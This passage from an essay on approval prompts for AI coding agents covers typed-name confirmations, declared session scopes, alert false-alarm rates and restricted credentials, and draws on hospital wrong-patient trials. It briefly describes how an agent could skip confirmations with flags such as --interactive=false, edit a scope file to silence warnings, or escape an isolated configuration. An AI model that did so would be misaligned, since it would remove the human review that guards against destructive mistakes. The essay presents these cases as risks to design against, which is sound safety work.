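*Molly-Guard* (2025), a post on the networking blog ipspace.net, describes someone who ran `sudo poweroff` on their main server instead of a virtual machine, then installed molly-guard to guard against repeating the mistake. According to Debian's *molly-guard*, the program runs checks before commands such as `reboot` and `poweroff`, and continues only if they all succeed. In an SSH session, one check requires the person to type the hostname of the machine they are about to shut down.

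Molly-guard's prompt doesn't include the hostname, so someone who thinks they are on another machine will probably type that machine's name, and the shutdown won't go ahead. However, using `sudo` with `screen`, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, can hide the signs of an SSH login. The prompt then doesn't appear unless molly-guard is set to show it every time.

GitHub and the hosting company Heroku ask people to type a name instead. To delete a repository, a person clicks through two acknowledgements and types the repository's name, according to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*. A Linux Handbook tutorial adds that the box doesn't accept pasted text. Heroku's command-line tool displays a warning before it deletes an app. In the example from *【Heroku】アプリを削除したい!(Heroku CLI)* (2022), the user must type the app's name, `my-app`, or rerun the command with `--confirm my-app`. Heroku (2016)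 added the same step to some app transfers between accounts because the person making the transfer may lose access.

`kubectl delete --interactive` lists the type and name of each object it would delete and waits for a `y`. It then deletes only objects on that list. Kubernetes' *KEP-3895* (2023), the proposal for this option, cites a user who meant to delete the storage claims in one namespace but typed `pv` instead of `pvc` and deleted every storage volume in the cluster.

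The preview in the proposal's examples doesn't name the cluster. If the shop's developer ran the command in the test folder while the live cluster was active, the preview would list only `web`, as it would for the intended deletion. *Kubectl Confirm*, an add-on, shows the Kubernetes context, cluster, user and namespace before requesting confirmation. Another add-on, described in *A kubectl plugin to prevent shooting yourself in the foot*, includes the context's name in the confirmation question.

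Kubernetes left interactive deletion off by default to avoid breaking existing scripts. Kubernetes' *Kubectl user preferences (kuberc)* now encourages people to turn it on in their own settings, but a command that includes `--interactive=false` still skips the confirmation prompt.

That exception matters more with agents because an agent writes the whole command. It can add `--interactive=false`, or `--confirm my-app` for Heroku, so that no person has to type anything. It may also bypass the web page that contains the box. DigitalOcean's *How to Destroy Apps in App Platform* describes a control panel that requires the app's name, but its example API request needs only the app's identifier and an access token. The harness therefore has to prompt for the name itself, in a box that only the reviewer can fill in.

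### Measurements from hospitals

The best measurements of confirmations that interrupt the user come from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes enter the right order in the wrong patient's record. That error is similar to running the right command on the wrong cluster.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked to confirm them, another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened, and the third had no extra step. Compared with no extra step, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 16% lower with the click (95% interval 2% to 28%) and 40% lower with the typed details (29% to 50%).

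The researchers counted a probable mistake when a clinician cancelled an order and soon placed it for another patient. In a sample they checked, 76% of these events were real mistakes. The method can't detect wrong orders that nobody corrects, so the trial doesn't show how well confirmations prevent them.

A smaller project in an emergency department asked staff to type the patient's initials and birth year, and wrong-patient orders fell by 35%. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that the step took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for people used to it. Staff said they often realised they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so part of the benefit may come from being stopped and asked.

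Only the riskiest commands would justify making the reviewer pause, because even short pauses add up. At five emergency departments in New York, clinicians had to wait at least 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and avoiding each one took about an hour and a half of doctors' time.

Clinicians also have an advantage over many reviewers because they know which patient they meant to treat. A reviewer who doesn't know which cluster the task calls for could type `live.shop.example` correctly and still not know whether it's the right one.

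### Do people type the name without thinking?

Some do. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues included a typed confirmation in their experiments on security dialogs, with pasting disabled. In one experiment, people had to retype the name of a software publisher before installing its program. For some of them, the name was a suspicious misspelling of Microsoft:

| | Plain dialog | Typed name |
|---|---|---|
| Installed from the suspicious publisher | 53 of 87 (61%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |
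| Installed from the real publisher | 64 of 101 (63%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

Typing the name roughly halved the bad installations and barely affected the good ones. Of the 31 people who typed the suspicious name and went ahead, 23 could pick it out of a list afterwards, so they had read it. Some participants said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Repetition seems to weaken the effect of making people type less than it weakens other cues. In the experiment where a familiar field changed to contain an important message, about 74% of people who had to retype the field responded the first time, compared with 14% of those with the plain dialog. *Harder to Ignore*, the follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. With the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded to about a third. The two designs that made people interact with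 the field showed no such decline.

But the field in the first of these experiments showed people which button to press. `live.shop.example` includes no such instruction, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is right. The first experiment also lasted about five minutes, rather than months of daily work.

Typing should prevent the kind of mistake that a maintainer of HTTPie, a program for sending web requests, once made. The maintainer had just made an empty profile repository private on their own account and wanted to do the same for the HTTPie organisation. *How we lost 54k GitHub stars* explains that GitHub names these repositories differently for people and organisations. The maintainer chose `httpie/cli`, the main project, instead of `httpie/.github`. Making the main project private permanently removed the bookmarks of about 54,000 users.

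They had probably typed the project's name to confirm the change. The post mentions only a confirmation box, but typing the name is a step in GitHub's *About repository visibility changes*, older instructions for the version of GitHub that companies run themselves. In GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*, people now click through acknowledgements instead.

The maintainer mainly complained that the warning looked the same for an empty repository and one with 54,000 bookmarks. A typed box for the shop should therefore also state the consequence, such as "deletes `web` and `payments`". Someone who copies the name without thinking may still notice that the command will delete a payment service.

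Molly-guard's approach is stronger in principle, because the person has to supply the name from memory and the program checks it. In an approval prompt, though, the reviewer could copy the name from the context card, and hiding the card would remove information they need. A declared scope avoids this problem because the person states once, when the session starts, where the work should happen, and the harness compares each command with that answer.

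### Why most alerts could be false

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how rare the mistakes are. As an illustration, suppose that 1 command in 1,000 targets the wrong place and that a mismatch alert catches 90% of these. For 100,000 commands, two false-alarm rates give very different results:

| | 2% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected commands | 100 | 100 |
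| Real alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts (from 99,900 correct commands) | 1,998 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 47% |

At the 2% false-alarm rate, someone who answers forty prompts a day would see about four false alarms in a working week and a real one every five or six weeks. They would dismiss more than twenty alerts before the first one that mattered. At the 0.1% rate, they would see roughly one false alarm for each real one, so they would have good reason to read every alert.

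Nobody knows the true rate of mistakes in agents' commands. For comparison, Columbia University puts wrong-patient orders at 58 per 100,000 in one large medical centre, and the rate in the New York emergency departments started at 200 per 100,000. If the calculation uses these rates, 3% to 8% of alerts would be real at the higher false-alarm rate, and 34% to 64% at the lower one. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the exact frequency of mistakes.

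Checking only commands that delete or overwrite something reduces the number of alerts, but not necessarily the share that are false. If one command in twenty does this, the reviewer sees a twentieth as many alerts. If these commands are no more likely than others to go to the wrong place, 4% of the remaining alerts will be real, just as before.

To make alerts more believable, the tool has to define a mismatch more narrowly. It could alert when a command deletes something on a server outside the declared scope, which correct commands seldom do, rather than whenever the directory changes, which happens many times a day and is nearly always harmless. More believable alerts are worth missing some mistakes. If a stricter rule caught only 60% of misdirected commands but had a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, three in four alerts would be real. The mistakes it missed would still appear on the ordinary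 context card.

### Who declares the expected context?

The person who starts the session is the best source for its scope, because they know the task. They could state that the agent may change things only on `test.shop.example` and in `/home/dev/shop/test`. The scope should contain server addresses and full paths, not labels such as `test`. But declaring it takes effort, and a hurried developer may list every cluster they have.

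A tool could instead take the scope from wherever the session starts. This takes no effort, but it fails when the starting point is wrong, as it was for the developer whose session loaded `.env.production`. A team could also keep the scope in a project file, but the agent must not be able to edit that file, or it could change the scope to match its command and prevent the warning. The agent shouldn't declare its own scope either, because if it mistakenly thinks the task belongs on production, its declaration will contain the same mistake.

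Agents also leave the scope for good reasons. An agent fixing a bug may need to read the live cluster's logs, and one preparing a release will eventually have to change production. Separate scopes for reading and changing would handle the log reading. The developer could allow reads on both clusters but changes only on the test cluster, so `kubectl get pods` on the live cluster would raise no alert.

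For the second case, the harness should request approval for the scope separately from the command, for example with "Allow changes on `live.shop.example` for this command only?" If the developer allows changes there for the rest of the session, the afternoon's deletion will run without an alert, because production is now in scope. A time limit of perhaps half an hour would be a reasonable compromise for a release with many steps. The harness should keep showing the wider scope until the limit expires.

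The range of values that should count as expected also depends on the kind of context. For the directory, a folder and everything below it works, since agents move around constantly. For Git, "any branch except `main`" is better than a single branch name, because agents often create branches. A new environment variable is rarely worth an alert unless it selects the command's target.

### Phones, colour and long paths

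A phone notification may show only the first few words of a request, so the target has to come first. "LIVE SHOP: delete `web`, `payments`" is useful even if the phone cuts off the rest. If the message begins with the agent's name and a long path, the phone may cut it off before the cluster's name.

Typing a server's address on a phone is slow, and many chat apps let people approve with a button or a reaction. A tool could ask for a short reply such as `approve live`, although the phone may suggest the word after a few uses. For a deletion outside the scope, the tool should perhaps refuse approval by chat and send the reviewer to a computer, where the full card is available. That would annoy someone on call and away from their desk, so it should apply to very few commands.

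Like a coloured shell prompt, a red highlight isn't enough for colour-blind people or for chat messages. The interface should label the mismatch in words, such as "outside this session's scope", next to the value, perhaps with a border or symbol.

Long paths are harder, because the usual ways of shortening them can remove the part that matters. Take these two folders:

- `/home/dev/clients/shop/releases/test/manifests`
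- `/home/dev/clients/shop/releases/live/manifests`

A tool that keeps the beginning and the end would shorten both the live and test paths to `/home/dev/…/manifests`. A better method is to compare the path with the expected one and keep everything from the first folder that differs. The card would then read `…/live/manifests (expected …/test/manifests)`. If the paths match, what the tool cuts matters much less. The same method works for server names.

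Shortening can't help when the full names are nearly identical, as GitLab's `db1` and `db2` were. Hospitals have had the same problem with newborns, who often have temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson". One intensive care unit added the mother's first name, giving "Wendysgirl Jackson", and Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed, but the result suggests that a team could prevent some mistakes by giving its servers more distinct names, such as `primary` and `copy`.

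### Restricting access instead

Many engineers would object that this effort is misplaced. If the agent's credentials work only on the test cluster, `kubectl delete -f .` fails on production even if a tired reviewer approves it. In *[RFC] Protecting users of kubectl delete*, an early discussion of confirmations, the maintainers of `kubectl` say that cluster operators should also restrict permissions.

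There are three main ways to do this. The agent can have its own credentials, which the production server rejects or accepts only for reading. It can run with its own configuration, as in the shells that hold a single Kubernetes context. Finally, nobody, including the developer, needs permanent access to production. They can request access for a particular task, and it expires an hour or so later. Separate credentials are the strongest option because the server enforces them, whereas an agent can get around an isolated configuration.

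Separate credentials would have prevented the shop developer's deletion that afternoon, and temporary access probably would have too. They would also have stopped the agent that loaded the wrong settings file, unless the file contained working production credentials. No context display can offer that much certainty, so a team that can restrict access should do so before designing its approval prompts.

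The objection to restriction is that people work around it. Some hospitals tried to prevent wrong-patient orders by letting clinicians open only one record at a time. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and about 4.5 million ordering sessions. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither this trial nor several less rigorous studies showed a reduction in errors. Clinicians under such limits reported using colleagues' logins and giving orders aloud. The latest US safety guide no longer recommends the limit.

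The comparison is only partly fair. A clinician with one record open can still open the wrong one, whereas a server that rejects the agent's credentials does block the command. But workarounds are a problem in both cases. If getting temporary access takes an hour, a developer with an urgent fault may paste their own production keys into the agent's session, and the restriction protects nothing. The effort of separating accounts can also put people off doing it, as it did Grigorev even after he lost his course platform.

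Showing the context still helps when permissions can't distinguish the right target from the wrong one. During a release, the agent needs to change production, but it could change the wrong part. Credentials that let an engineer repair one database server in a pair will usually work on the other. On a developer's own computer, an agent that is allowed to delete the `build` folder in one project can often delete it in another. Small teams with only one account have this problem with nearly everything.

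Granting an agent temporary access also requires an approval prompt. A request for "production access for one hour" leaves out as much context as the text of a command does. The person approving it needs to see which account and server the agent will reach and what it will be able to change there.
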